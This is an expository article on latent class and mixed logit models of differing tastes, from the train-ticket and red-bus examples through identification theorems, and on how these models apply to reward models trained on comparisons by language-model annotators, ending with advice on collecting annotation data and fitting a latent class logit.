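# Latent class and mixed logit models of differences in taste, and their use for language-model annotators

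## Choice models and why tastes must be allowed to differ

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people choose one option from a finite list, such as a train rather than a bus. Analysts fit it to recorded choices to estimate how much weight people give to price, speed and other differences between the options. Transport planners use the results to forecast demand for services that don't exist yet, and marketers use them to set prices. The simplest version assumes that everyone has the same weights. Latent class and mixed logit models, which economists and marketing researchers have developed since about 1980, allow the weights to differ between people.

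Companies that build language models also use choice models. They pay people, known as annotators, to compare pairs of responses, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, whose scores guide the language model's further training. A reward model is usually a choice model with one set of tastes for everybody.

### Utility and the logit formula

Take a traveler who can buy a fast train ticket, at €40 for two hours, or a slow one, at €25 for three. Utility is the overall worth of a ticket to the traveler, expressed as a single number:

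U = β₁ × price + β₂ × hours + ε

The two βs are taste coefficients, the weights the traveler gives to each attribute. Both are negative here because people dislike paying and sitting on trains. The last term, ε, is random from the analyst's point of view. In a random utility model, people pick the option with the highest utility, and part of that utility is random in this sense.

Suppose β₁ is −0.10 per euro and β₂ is −1 per hour. The known part of utility, V, is then −6.0 for the fast ticket and −5.5 for the slow one. Dividing β₂ by β₁ shows that an hour is worth €10 to this traveler. The fast ticket costs €15 more and saves one hour, so the slow ticket has a slightly higher V.

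Because ε is unobserved, the analyst can only assign probabilities to choices. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, attribute ε to unrecorded features of the options and unmeasured characteristics of the person. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, adds untrustworthy survey answers and people with inconsistent preferences.

The logit follows from one assumption about ε: that it is independent from option to option and has the extreme value (or Gumbel) distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The probability that a person picks option i is then its exponentiated utility divided by the sum over every option j on offer:

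P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

With two options, a and b, this simplifies to

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Vₐ − V_b)))

For the tickets, the difference is −0.5 and the probability of buying the fast one is 38%.

Only differences in utility affect choices, so adding 100 to the utility of both tickets changes nothing. Utility also has no natural unit, so analysts fix the variance of ε, and the coefficients then show the effects of price and time relative to the size of ε. The multiplier common to all the coefficients is called the scale. A traveler with a larger scale, and so coefficients of −0.20 and −2, would still value an hour at €10 but would buy the fast ticket only 27% of the time, because the random term would have less influence on the choice.

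### The same formula in reward models

Statisticians know the two-option logit as the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and developers train most reward models on it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′, when both answer the prompt x:

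P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Here r is the reward. Put V in its place and this is the ticket formula.

The match is closer when the reward is linear. A language model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, φ(x, y), and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so that r = η·φ(x, y), where η is the list of weights. Liu and colleagues show that fitting η is then a logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two responses being compared. A transport economist runs the same regression on the differences in price and hours, with β in place of η. The lists are far longer than a ticket's two attributes (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta), and in practice developers train the rest of the network along with the final layer. But the same η applies to every annotator, even though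 Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as heterogeneous across annotators.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Dividing P(i) by P(k) in the logit formula cancels the sums and leaves exp(Vᵢ − Vₖ). The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is available. Economists call this independence from irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. IIA lets Betancourt work out the choice probabilities for any smaller set of options directly from those for the full set. Developers also rely on it when they train a reward model on pairs of responses and then use it to rank a dozen.

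IIA can also produce badly wrong predictions. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and a blue bus, and the operator adds a second bus, identical except that it is red. This gives drivers no new reason to switch, so we would expect 50% to keep driving and 25% to ride each bus. Under IIA, however, the odds of car against blue bus must stay at one to one. Since the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options gets a third, and the share who drive falls from a half to a third only because a bus of another color was added. In Betancourt's general version, with initial odds of r to 1 for the car, its share drops from r/(1 + r) to r/(2 + r). Betancourt adds that this drop could be reasonable if the second bus shortened the wait or freed up seats.

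Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, describe the same problem with electric cars. Among households with the same observed characteristics, a logit predicts that a new electric car will take the same proportion of buyers from large luxury cars as from small gasoline cars. If the electric car is the size of a subcompact, most people would expect it to take a larger proportion from subcompacts.

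Much of the error comes from treating the commuters as alike. Suppose half of them favor the car by nine to one and the other half favor the bus by nine to one, so the overall split is still even. If we add the red bus and apply the logit to each half separately, the car's share falls from 90% to 82% in the first half and from 10% to 5% in the second. Its overall share falls from 50% to 44%, rather than to 33%. With tastes of 99 to one, it would fall only to 49%. IIA still holds for each commuter but not for the population, because the red bus takes most of its riders from the blue one.

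### One set of coefficients for two kinds of traveler

Differences in taste also distort the coefficients. Suppose half of a railway's customers are hurried and half are thrifty, and the railway asks all of them whether they would pay €15 more to save an hour, and whether they would pay €30 more. A single logit has two coefficients, so an analyst can fit it to match the two average answers exactly. The last row below is a question the railway did not ask.

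| | Hurried half | Thrifty half | Average of the halves | Single logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste coefficient, per euro | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Taste coefficient, per hour | −3.5 | −1.0 | −2.25 | −0.78 |
| Value of an hour | €35 | €5 | €20 | €15 |
| Would pay €15 to save one hour | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| Would pay €30 to save one hour | 62% | 1% | 31% | 31% |
| Would pay €15 to save three hours | nearly 100% | 50% | 75% | 83% |

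The single logit fits the average perfectly on the questions the railway asked, but no customer values an hour at the €15 it estimates. Both fitted coefficients are closer to zero than those of either group, because the analyst has attributed the disagreement between the groups to randomness within each person. The model's forecast for the new question is off by eight percentage points.

A model with a single coefficient for everyone can miss an attribute that divides people. If half the travelers like a quiet car (a coefficient of +2) and the other half dislike it just as much (−2), the single coefficient is zero, and an analyst would conclude that nobody cares whether the car is quiet.

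Data about the travelers can partly solve this problem. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of New York University lecture slides, Greene lets each taste coefficient vary with characteristics such as age, sex and income. This helps to the extent that those characteristics predict tastes. Two people of the same age and income may still differ in whether they care more about saving time or money, so the analyst also needs a model of the differences that the data don't record.

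Such a model is much easier to fit with panel data, which record several choices for each person and link them to that person. A 50% share for the fast ticket could come from two opposed groups, hurried and thrifty travelers, or from people who each choose at random with even odds. If everyone answers the €15 question twice, the repeated answers help distinguish the two cases, because people choosing at random give the same answer both times 50% of the time, while the hurried and thrifty travelers do so 79% of the time.

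Three methods use such data. The latent class logit places each person in one of a few unobserved classes and gives each class its own taste coefficients; the analyst estimates those coefficients and the size of each class. In a mixed logit, the taste coefficients vary across people according to a mixing distribution, usually a continuous one such as the normal, and the analyst estimates its mean and spread. McFadden and Train treat the latent class logit as the special case of the mixed logit in which the mixing distribution has finitely many points. Hierarchical Bayes estimates the mixing distribution and each person's own coefficients together, so the whole sample's answers help estimate the tastes of someone who has answered only a few questions.

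### Where the methods came from

The first mixed logits grew out of American energy policy. By the late 1970s the federal government was setting fuel-economy standards for cars, manufacturers were making cars smaller, and officials wanted to know how much downsizing buyers would accept. *Motor Vehicle Demand Models* (1981), a review by Charles River Associates for the US Department of Transportation, found that the department's large forecasting model could not answer this question because demand in the model responded to prices and running costs but not to a car's size or comfort. Newer logit models did include such attributes, but the consultants objected that IIA "almost certainly does not apply to the auto market." They had also concluded from their own earlier work that buyers vary too much for anyone to talk casually about how "the consumer" will react.

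Two papers from 1980 let taste coefficients vary across buyers. J. Hayden Boyd and Robert Mellman studied the effect of fuel-economy standards on the car market, and Scott Cardell and Frederick Dunbar studied the social cost of downsizing. Brownstone and Train describe these as apparently the earliest applications of the mixed logit. Limited computing power was the obstacle at the time. A mixed logit probability is an average of logit probabilities over all the tastes in the population. It generally has no closed formula, so with individual data a computer must approximate it separately for each person. Both papers used market shares instead of individual purchases, so they needed to do the calculation only once. A later article against fuel-economy standards, hosted online by the Cato Institute, cites Boyd and Mellman for the finding that most American car buyers put a high value on style,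 performance and size.

Marketers wanted to know who switches brands when a price changes. Researchers had long studied brand switching, but they typically left price out. Kamakura and Russell (1989), in *A Probabilistic Choice Model for Market Segmentation and Elasticity Structure*, used a latent class logit to divide shoppers into segments that differed in both brand preference and sensitivity to price. They applied it to competition between national brands and stores' own labels in one product category. A brand manager can use such segments to predict whether a discount would attract a rival's loyal customers or only the shoppers who always buy whatever is cheapest.

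Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi wanted estimates for individual customers, which a firm needs to tailor offers to each household. In a *Journal of Econometrics* article published around the turn of 1999 and quoted by Greene, they complained that economists tend to regard differences between people as "a statistical nuisance parameter problem." They used hierarchical Bayes to deal with how little data each customer supplies. Their *Hierarchical Bayes Model* reports that people often tire after 15 to 20 answers in a conjoint survey (in which respondents judge products described by their attributes), and that purchase histories of more than 20 observations are rare in all but a few product categories.

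Transport economists were trying to forecast sales of cars that few people could yet buy. Brownstone and Train used a survey that began with telephone interviews of 7,387 households in urban California. A mailed questionnaire then asked respondents to choose among six hypothetical vehicles, which combined three fuels with two body types. By then computers could approximate each person's choice probabilities by averaging the logit formula over many random draws of tastes. McFadden and Train also applied the mixed logit to demand for alternative vehicles. They justified the method more generally by proving that, under mild conditions, it can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

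### Matching terms

Economists and machine-learning researchers use many of the same words, sometimes with different meanings. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns about "agent," "learning," "policy" and above all "model," which means a set of falsifiable restrictions to an econometrician and a simulator to a reinforcement learning researcher. The terms below correspond more closely. Attributes and features are the least similar pair, because a transport analyst chooses the attributes and can name them, whereas a trained network produces the features, most of which have no names.

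| Marketing and transport | Reward modeling | In the train example |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Annotator | Traveler |
| Product or option | Response | Ticket |
| Choice set | Two responses to one prompt | The fast and the slow ticket |
| Attribute | Feature, φ | Price, hours |
| Taste coefficient, β | Weight, η | −0.10 per euro |
| Utility, V | Reward, r | −6.0 for the fast ticket |
| Segment or class | Preference type | Hurried or thrifty travelers |

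## Checking whether the data can reveal differences in taste

Software will fit a latent class or mixed logit model to almost any set of choices, including choices that several quite different populations could have made. Analysts should therefore first check that the model is identified, meaning that only one set of parameters could have produced the distribution of the data. If two sets could have produced it, a larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the distribution that both sets share.

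### Two populations with the same answers

Suppose annotators each compare a long response with a short one. They might all be indifferent and pick at random. Or half might have taste coefficients β and prefer long responses, while the other half have −β and prefer short ones just as strongly. If each person answers only once, both cases produce a 50% split for every pair of responses, so collecting more answers can't distinguish them.

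Asking everyone twice distinguishes the two worlds, as it did with the railway's €15 question. Suppose people in the divided world choose their preferred option 90% of the time. They pick it twice with probability 81% and the other option twice with probability 1%, so each person's two answers agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent people.

The two camps can also differ in size. In one population, 60% might have β and 40% −β, while in another, 20% have β and 80% are indifferent. On the same question, 58% of each population choose the long response (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% in the first, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% in the second). The shares choosing each response also match on every other pair. But if everyone answers the question twice, their two answers agree 82% of the time in the first population and 56% in the second.

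### What one choice and two choices reveal

A little algebra shows why the second answer helps. Write d for the difference in attributes between two options and u = β·d for the difference in utility. The logit formula for two options is the same as

1 / (1 + exp(−u)) = 1/2 + (1/2) tanh(u/2)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and changes sign when its argument does. Averaging over the population, with E for the average, gives the share who choose the first option:

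P = 1/2 + (1/2) E[tanh(β·d/2)]

Any mixing distribution f has a symmetric part, (f(β) + f(−β))/2, and an asymmetric part, (f(β) − f(−β))/2. The symmetric part gives β and −β equal weight, so its tanh terms cancel and it has no effect on P. A single binary choice per person therefore reveals only the asymmetric part.

Suppose the same person also chooses from a second pair, with attribute difference d′. Write t for tanh(β·d/2) and t′ for tanh(β·d′/2). If the random terms in the two choices are independent, the probability of choosing the first option both times is

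P(both) = (1/4) (1 + E[t] + E[t′] + E[t × t′])

The product t × t′ has the same value for β and −β because both factors change sign, so it provides information about the symmetric part. When the second question repeats the first, the answers agree with probability (1 + E[t²])/2. In the divided world t is 0.8 or −0.8, so E[t²] is 0.64 and the probability of agreement is again 82%.

Asking each person the same question twice does not reveal the whole mixing distribution. The repeat adds only one number, E[t²], and many populations have the same value. If 32% of people almost always choose the long response, 32% almost always choose the short one and 36% pick at random, the answers again split evenly and agree 82% of the time. To tell this population from the two camps, an analyst would need to ask different questions, or ask the same one four times (all four answers would match for 69% of people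 in this population and 66% in the two camps).

One choice per person can also reveal more than the example suggests. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) proves that, with suitably varied attributes, single binary choices identify a mixture of finitely many classes unless some class has coefficients of zero or two classes have exactly opposite coefficients. This is because a class of size w adds w/2 to the asymmetric part at its own coefficients β and subtracts w/2 at −β, so if no other class has coefficients −β, the analyst can read off both its size and its tastes. The hurried and thrifty railway customers meet this condition, since both groups dislike paying.

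### A single choice among three

Adding a third option also separates the two worlds. If each annotator chooses among one long response and two short ones, indifferent people choose the long one 33% of the time. In the divided world, under the logit formula, the half who like length choose it 82% of the time and the half who dislike it 5%, for an average of 44%. The third option breaks the symmetry between the halves because people who like length mostly choose the one long response, while those who dislike it divide between the two short ones.

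Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, turned this kind of asymmetry into a general theorem. Economists had been fitting mixed logits for 30 years, usually with a normal mixing distribution, and nobody had shown whether the data or the assumption of normality determined the result. The theorem says that the choices alone identify the mixing distribution under four conditions:

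- People choose among at least three options.
- The attributes vary continuously within some region, however small, around the point where every attribute is zero.
- People's tastes are independent of the attributes of the options they face.
- The moments of the mixing distribution (the averages of β, β², β³ and so on) do not grow too fast. The formal version is Carleman's condition. The normal distribution meets it, but the lognormal, a common choice for price coefficients, does not.

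The working paper behind the article, by Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), contains a proof that recovers the moments one at a time. Set the attributes of all options but one to zero, and let u be the utility of the remaining option. With three options the chance of choosing it is exp(u)/(2 + exp(u)), and near u = 0 this is

1/3 + (2/9)u + (1/27)u² + …

If there is one attribute x, then u = βx, and the share of the population choosing the option is

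1/3 + (2/9)E[β]x + (1/27)E[β²]x² + …

The analyst observes how this share changes with x. Its slope at zero gives E[β], its curvature gives E[β²], and higher derivatives give the higher moments. With several attributes, cross-derivatives give averages of products such as E[β₁β₂]. None of the derivatives of the logit formula vanishes at zero, so the analyst can recover every moment, and under Carleman's condition only one distribution has those moments.

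For two options the expansion is 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48 + …, which has no even powers of u after the constant, so the curvature at zero is zero whether people agree or disagree. Bajari and colleagues show that an analyst can still recover the even moments by assuming that the coefficients are independent. For example, E[β₂²] then equals E[β₁β₂²] divided by E[β₁]. The division fails when E[β₁] is zero, so the assumption does not help when the population is split evenly between two groups with exactly opposite tastes. An earlier proof for binary choice, by Hidehiko Ichimura and Scott Thompson, rules out such groups by requiring one coefficient to have the same sign for everybody. In a transport study that could be the coefficient on price. Reward modelers might argue that truthfulness also meets this requirement because nobody prefers a false answer to a true one, but opposite tastes are plausible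 for length, tone or political slant.

The theorem for three options relies heavily on the logit's assumption about the random term. An indifferent person chooses the long response 33% of the time only if the two short ones count as separate options. A person who regards them as duplicates, as commuters regard the red and blue buses, might first choose between long and short, and so pick the long one 50% of the time. An analyst using the logit could mistake this for a difference in taste between people. According to Bajari and colleagues, later proofs that don't assume the logit form need a coefficient with a known sign and an attribute that varies very widely.

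### Why identified tastes can still be hard to estimate

Identification concerns what unlimited data could reveal. Suppose that in one population half the people have a taste coefficient of +1 per hundred words of length and half have −1. In another, the coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A product team would want to treat these populations differently, since the first has two distinct camps and most people in the second care only mildly about length. If each person chooses among three responses, one of them a hundred words longer than the other two, the logit formula predicts that 36.6% of the first population and 36.0% of the second will choose the longer one. With 1,000 respondents the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the survey would not distinguish the two populations.

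Making the long response 200 words longer widens the gap to 42.5% versus 39.6%. The proof requires only tiny variations in the attributes, but large ones are also useful when the sample is limited.

Escanciano (2020), in *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity*, proved that the difficulty is general. Collecting four times as much data usually halves the error of an estimate. In a mixed logit with an unrestricted mixing distribution, no well-behaved estimator achieves this for the distribution's percentiles or for the share of people whose coefficient lies below a given value, such as the share of annotators who dislike long responses. Because the logit formula is smooth, people with slightly different coefficients make almost the same choices, and the analyst faces the same problem as in a regression with nearly identical explanatory variables.

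Assuming a normal distribution, or a small number of classes, restores the usual rate. Escanciano thinks these assumptions may be too strong and recommends flexible approximations with a penalty that reduces their variance. Either way, some of the apparent precision in a fitted mixing distribution comes from the analyst's assumptions.

Real studies also use a limited number of choice sets. In *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026) treat the observed choice probabilities as a finite number of restrictions on the mixing distribution. Many distributions can satisfy these restrictions and yet imply different forecasts for a choice set that nobody has faced, so the data may give only a lower and an upper bound. With r restrictions, a population with at most r + 2 types of taste is enough to produce any given forecast within the bounds.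 The problem is worse for an analyst who sees only market shares from one choice set. In the general setting of *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026), such an analyst can recover the sizes of the types only if there are at least as many options as types. Observing choices on several occasions strengthens identification.

### One comparison per annotator

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, applied these results to language models. They assume that an annotator's reward is linear in the features of a prompt and response, so the population of annotators follows a mixed logit. Their lemma on binary comparisons uses the example of β and −β to show that when each annotator compares only one pair, the data do not identify the mixing distribution, even with infinitely many annotators.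 They then restate the theorem of Fox and colleagues, under which the distribution is identified if each annotator makes one choice among three responses.

The theorem's conditions are harder to meet for text than for train tickets. Tastes must be independent of the features, so developers have to assign prompts and responses without regard to who will judge them. Letting annotators write their own prompts would break this condition. The features must also vary continuously in every direction. An economist designing a survey can choose any price and travel time, but nobody can adjust each of a network's 4,096 features separately. Many combinations of features may also be missing from the responses in a dataset.

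Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated annotators with tastes over 990 phrases, each scored on one of five personality traits. Classes A and B had exactly opposite coefficients and each made up 30% of the population; class C made up the other 40%. Every annotator made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The researchers then ran EM-DPO, their algorithm for sorting annotators into classes and training a language model for each. The table shows how accurately the resulting models predicted choices; guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last row comes from models trained on the true classes with a large amount of data.

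| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True classes known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third phrase helps in the two opposed classes, as the theory predicts, but the models are still much less accurate than they could be if the classes were known. The improvement isn't purely a test of the theorem, because a choice among three phrases gives more information than a choice between two, even when identification is not in doubt.

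### Two linked comparisons per annotator

Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that the standard practice of binary comparison is "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences, however large the dataset. This holds for the case they study, in which each annotator makes only one comparison. But most annotators make many, and a dataset that records which comparisons came from the same annotator can be used to estimate the product term E[t × t′].

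The moment-by-moment proof extends to this case. Give each annotator two comparisons whose attribute differences, d and d′, vary separately. With one attribute, the probability of choosing the first option both times is

1/4 + (1/8)E[β](d + d′) + (1/16)E[β²]d × d′ + …

The last term shown gives E[β²], which a single comparison could not. In general, differentiating once with respect to d and an odd number of times with respect to d′ gives each even moment, and single choices give the odd moments. Together these give all the moments, so two different binary comparisons per annotator identify the mixing distribution under the conditions that Fox and colleagues set for three options, as long as the random terms in the two answers are independent.

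*Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (2018) gives a related result for finitely many classes: three or more observations per person identify the whole model if the classes' coefficient vectors point in different directions. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022), which applies a mixture model to conjoint surveys, lists repeated choices as one of several features that should make identification easier, but offers simulations instead of a formal proof. It also suggests a bootstrap check, in which the analyst refits the model to many resampled datasets and looks for quite different solutions.

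Chidambaram and colleagues also prove a lemma that one annotator's comparisons determine that annotator's β if there are at least as many comparisons as features and the comparisons are sufficiently diverse. With thousands of features, learning each annotator's β this way is hopeless. It is harder still because the lemma assumes that the annotator's exact choice probability for each pair is known, whereas each answer is only a single yes or no. But a developer who wants to know how tastes are distributed doesn't need to learn each annotator's tastes exactly, just as a pollster can learn how a country divides without finding out everything about any one voter.

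### Persistent disagreement and noise

Developers may want something simpler than the full mixing distribution, namely how much of the disagreement on a given question comes from lasting differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to measure this without assuming a logit. Code the two answers as +1 and −1. Each annotator then has an average answer m, between −1 and 1, that they would give if asked the question over and over. The persistent component of disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across annotators. Their result is

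(disagreement between two annotators) − (disagreement between one annotator's two answers) = τ/2

In the divided world, two different annotators disagree 50% of the time, and one annotator's two answers differ 18% of the time. The gap of 32 percentage points gives τ = 0.64. In the indifferent world, both rates are 50%, so τ is zero.

Saravanan and colleagues also consider annotators who have no preference but must choose. An even split could come from people who choose inconsistently, from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, or from people who would have preferred to abstain and chose at random. Measuring τ requires repeated answers, and measuring the share who abstain requires an option to abstain. Developers can average out inconsistent answers, offer different models to groups with firm preferences, and ask for clarification when a question has no clear answer.

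The formula requires an annotator's two answers to be independent once that person's stable tastes are accounted for. The estimate of τ will be too large if people remember their first answer and repeat it, or if some annotators habitually pick the response on the left and others the one on the right. A large τ also need not reflect a difference in values, because annotators may have read the instructions differently.

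Annotators are far from consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares scores that the same annotators gave to similar prompts in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and reports many differences of 15 points or more. Some of these differences may be reasonable, because the prompts were not identical. But a developer who treated all disagreement as a difference in taste would exaggerate how divided the annotators are.

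Estimating τ for a single question takes many repeated answers. The worst-case guarantee of Saravanan and colleagues requires about 15,000 repeated pairs, and four times as many single answers, to classify one question correctly with 95% confidence when τ is 0.1 away from the developer's cutoff. Their simulations, in which the cases were further apart, worked with at most 64 repeats per question. For most projects, it is more practical to estimate the average gap over many questions, which needs only a few repeats of each.

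### Rankings and the number of classes

Annotators sometimes rank several responses instead of choosing one. The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices, first of the best response in the whole set, then of the best of those that remain, and so on. A longer ranking contains more choices by one person, so it can partly substitute for linked comparisons.

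Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that if everyone ranks the same m options, a mixture of k classes is not identifiable when m is at most 2k − 1. Two classes therefore need at least four options, and four classes need at least eight. For two classes, four options are also sufficient.

Their proof constructs a counterexample in which one option's score varies by class and all the other options tie. The probability of a ranking then depends only on that option's position, so m probabilities fully describe each class. With 2k different classes, where 2k is larger than m, these lists of probabilities must be linearly dependent. Zhao and colleagues show that the dependence has k positive and k negative coefficients. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two different mixtures of k classes with the same distribution of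 rankings.

This counterexample is a special case, since real options rarely all tie. The same paper shows that, with six or more options, identification fails only for a negligible set of parameter values if k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!. For ten options that allows 24 classes, although some parameter values already can't be identified with six. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) finds that identification of two logit classes can also fail only for a negligible set of parameter values. The limit still matters for short rankings. Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier study that divided Irish voters into four blocs from their rankings of five candidates. Neither of their positive results covers that case, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

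*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the limit to reward modeling and illustrated it with four responses. Suppose half the annotators rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. If each annotator ranks only three of the four, the data look the same as if the halves had ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In both cases annotators are split over A and B and over C and D, but the data don't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. A ranking of all four would show this, as would asking the same person to compare A with B and then C with D.

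Li and colleagues also ran a synthetic test. Each response was a list of integers, and each class ranked the responses by the integer at a different position. They trained a small language model to sort rankings into two, three or four classes. When each ranking covered only two responses, the model did barely better than guessing for three or four classes, even with 100,000 rankings. It recovered the classes when each ranking covered more responses.

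Part of this improvement would occur even if the classes' tastes were known perfectly, because classes often agree about a pair. With three classes and random integers, a single comparison would allow at most 58% correct assignments, compared with 33% from guessing. The model's near-random results were well below 58%, so it did fail to learn the classes. It is less clear whether a lack of identification caused the failure. The limit of Zhao and colleagues applies to one fixed set of options with freely chosen scores, whereas these responses varied and each class followed one simple rule throughout. The result on single binary choices suggests that a linear model could identify such classes from varied pairs, since no class is the mirror image of another. However, a flexible neural network is not restricted to linear functions, and the fitting algorithm may also have stopped at a poor solution.

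Their remedy, MoPLEx, lengthens the rankings by using a language model to generate extra responses to each prompt and placing them below all the responses the annotator ranked. It then fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, using an approximation to avoid running the network on every response. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with rankings of four responses under four criteria, including honesty and helpfulness, MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion. Earlier mixtures of Bradley-Terry models assigned at most 27.2% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. On pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles, MoPLEx assigned 57.1% correctly, compared with at most 19.6% for the earlier models.

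Adding generated responses doesn't solve the identification problem, so these gains must have another explanation. A language model with no information about the annotator writes the responses, and the procedure always ranks them last. Two mixtures that produce the same rankings of the original responses will therefore produce the same lengthened rankings. Li and colleagues prove that a longer set restores identification, but their proof uses the probability that a generated response comes first, an event their procedure never records. To get this benefit, developers would have to ask annotators to rank the extra responses.

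The assumption that generated responses rank last is also doubtful. In a check on UltraFeedback, over 81% of them scored below the existing responses and none reached the top two places. But nearly a fifth did not rank last, and the scores came from models trained on the same data, not from people. The assumption should be less accurate when the generating model is good. It also imposes the same judgment on every class, so if one group of annotators would have liked the generated responses, the algorithm removes a difference in taste that it is supposed to find.

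The extra responses may still help stabilize the fit. Without them, the accuracy of predicted rankings on UltraFeedback fell from 75.0% to 70.7%, still well above the 60.6% of the best earlier mixture. Even a single Plackett-Luce model with the extra responses reached 65.5%, so much of the advantage came from other parts of the method.

MoPLEx also assigns a class to each ranking separately. This suits UltraFeedback, where the classes are criteria, but with human annotators it would ignore which rankings came from the same person. Somebody who ranked 20 sets of responses could end up in several classes, and the algorithm would have to infer each class from a single ranking instead of all 20.

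### What to collect

Researchers can easily prevent most of these problems before collecting data, but they cannot fix them afterward. A study that aims to measure differences in taste should follow six rules.

1. Store an identifier for the person with every choice. A random code is sufficient, provided it stays the same across sessions.
2. Ask each person several different questions. Two is the theoretical minimum for the mixing distribution, and more will make the estimates less fragile. Allenby and Rossi's figure of 15 to 20 answers before people tire is a sensible starting point for the length of one session.
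3. Vary the attributies independently of one another and assign the questions at random. If the longer response is always the more polite one, no amount of data will separate a taste for length from a taste for politeness. Include both small and large differences.
4. Repeat some questions to the same person, far enough apart that the first answer is no longer fresh in memory, and reverse the order of the responses the second time.
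5. Include some sets of three or more responses, avoid near-duplicates within a set, and have the annotator rank every response that will enter the model.
6. Let people abstain, and record separately whether they found the responses equally good, could not judge them or refused to answer. A single "no answer" button would combine all three.

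## Fitting a latent class logit

To fit a latent class logit, the analyst has to estimate the classes' shares and taste coefficients without knowing who belongs to which class.

### The likelihood of one person's choices

Take a railway on which 60% of customers are hurried and pick the fast train 80% of the time, while the other 40% are thrifty and pick it 40% of the time. One traveler chooses between the two trains on four occasions and takes the fast one every time. A hurried traveler does this with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.4096, and a thrifty one with probability 0.4⁴, or 0.0256. The analyst doesn't know which kind of traveler this is, and so weights the two figures by the class shares:

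0.6 × 0.4096 + 0.4 × 0.0256 = 0.256

In general, write π_q for the share of class q, β_q for its taste coefficients and y_it for the option that person i chose on occasion t. The likelihood of the person's whole sequence of choices is

L_i = Σ_q π_q Π_t P(y_it | β_q)

where Π_t multiplies over occasions and P is the ordinary logit formula. The analyst looks for the shares and coefficients that maximize the sum of ln L_i over everyone in the data.

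The product over choices has to be inside the sum over classes because a person stays in the same class from one choice to the next. Suppose an analyst instead averaged over the classes for each choice and then multiplied the averages. The probability of a fast ticket on any one occasion is 0.64, so the probability of four in a row would be 0.64⁴, or 0.168. This method would be correct if travelers drew a new class before every purchase. Among 1,000 travelers, it predicts that 168 always take the fast train, but the true figure is 256. It also ignores which choices came from the same person, so the data are no more informative than one choice each from four times as many people.

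Within a class, the formula treats a person's choices as independent. Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, note that this may be a strong assumption when a survey asks each respondent a long series of questions, because unobserved factors may carry over from one answer to the next.

### Who belongs to which class

By Bayes' theorem, a person's posterior probability of belonging to a class is that class's term in the sum divided by the whole sum. After one fast ticket, the probability that the traveler is hurried is 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.64, or 0.75. After four fast tickets, it is 0.24576 / 0.256, or 0.96.

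The traveler's odds of being in the hurried class start at 3 to 2. Each fast ticket doubles those odds, because hurried travelers buy one 80% of the time and thrifty travelers 40%, so four fast tickets raise them to 24 to 1. A slow ticket divides the odds by three, because hurried travelers buy one 20% of the time and thrifty travelers 60%.

The starting odds need not be the same for everybody. In a membership model, class shares depend on a person's observed characteristics z_i, such as age, through a second logit:

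π_iq = exp(θ_q·z_i) / Σ_c exp(θ_c·z_i)

Only differences between the θs matter, so the analyst sets one class's θ to zero.

In his lecture slides, Greene fits a latent class logit to simulated data on 400 shoe buyers, who each chose eight times among three brands and buying nothing. One class cares about fashion (a coefficient of 3.03, against −0.09 for quality), another about quality (2.72, against −0.17 for fashion), and a third about both. Sex and age predict membership. The estimates give a man under 25 an 86% chance of being in the fashion class, and a woman of 40 or over a 14% chance.

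A membership model is most useful for people who haven't made any choices yet, but forecasts for them can be poor. Tuma and Decker (2013), in *Finite Mixture Models in Market Segmentation*, review a simulation study by Andrews and colleagues with more than 800 datasets. Mixture models were clearly better than simpler clustering procedures at finding the true segments, but worse at forecasting the responses of new consumers when only their characteristics were known. The recorded characteristics also often can't explain membership, so Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2007), in *A systematic comparison of continuous and discrete mixture models*, estimate one constant share per class instead.

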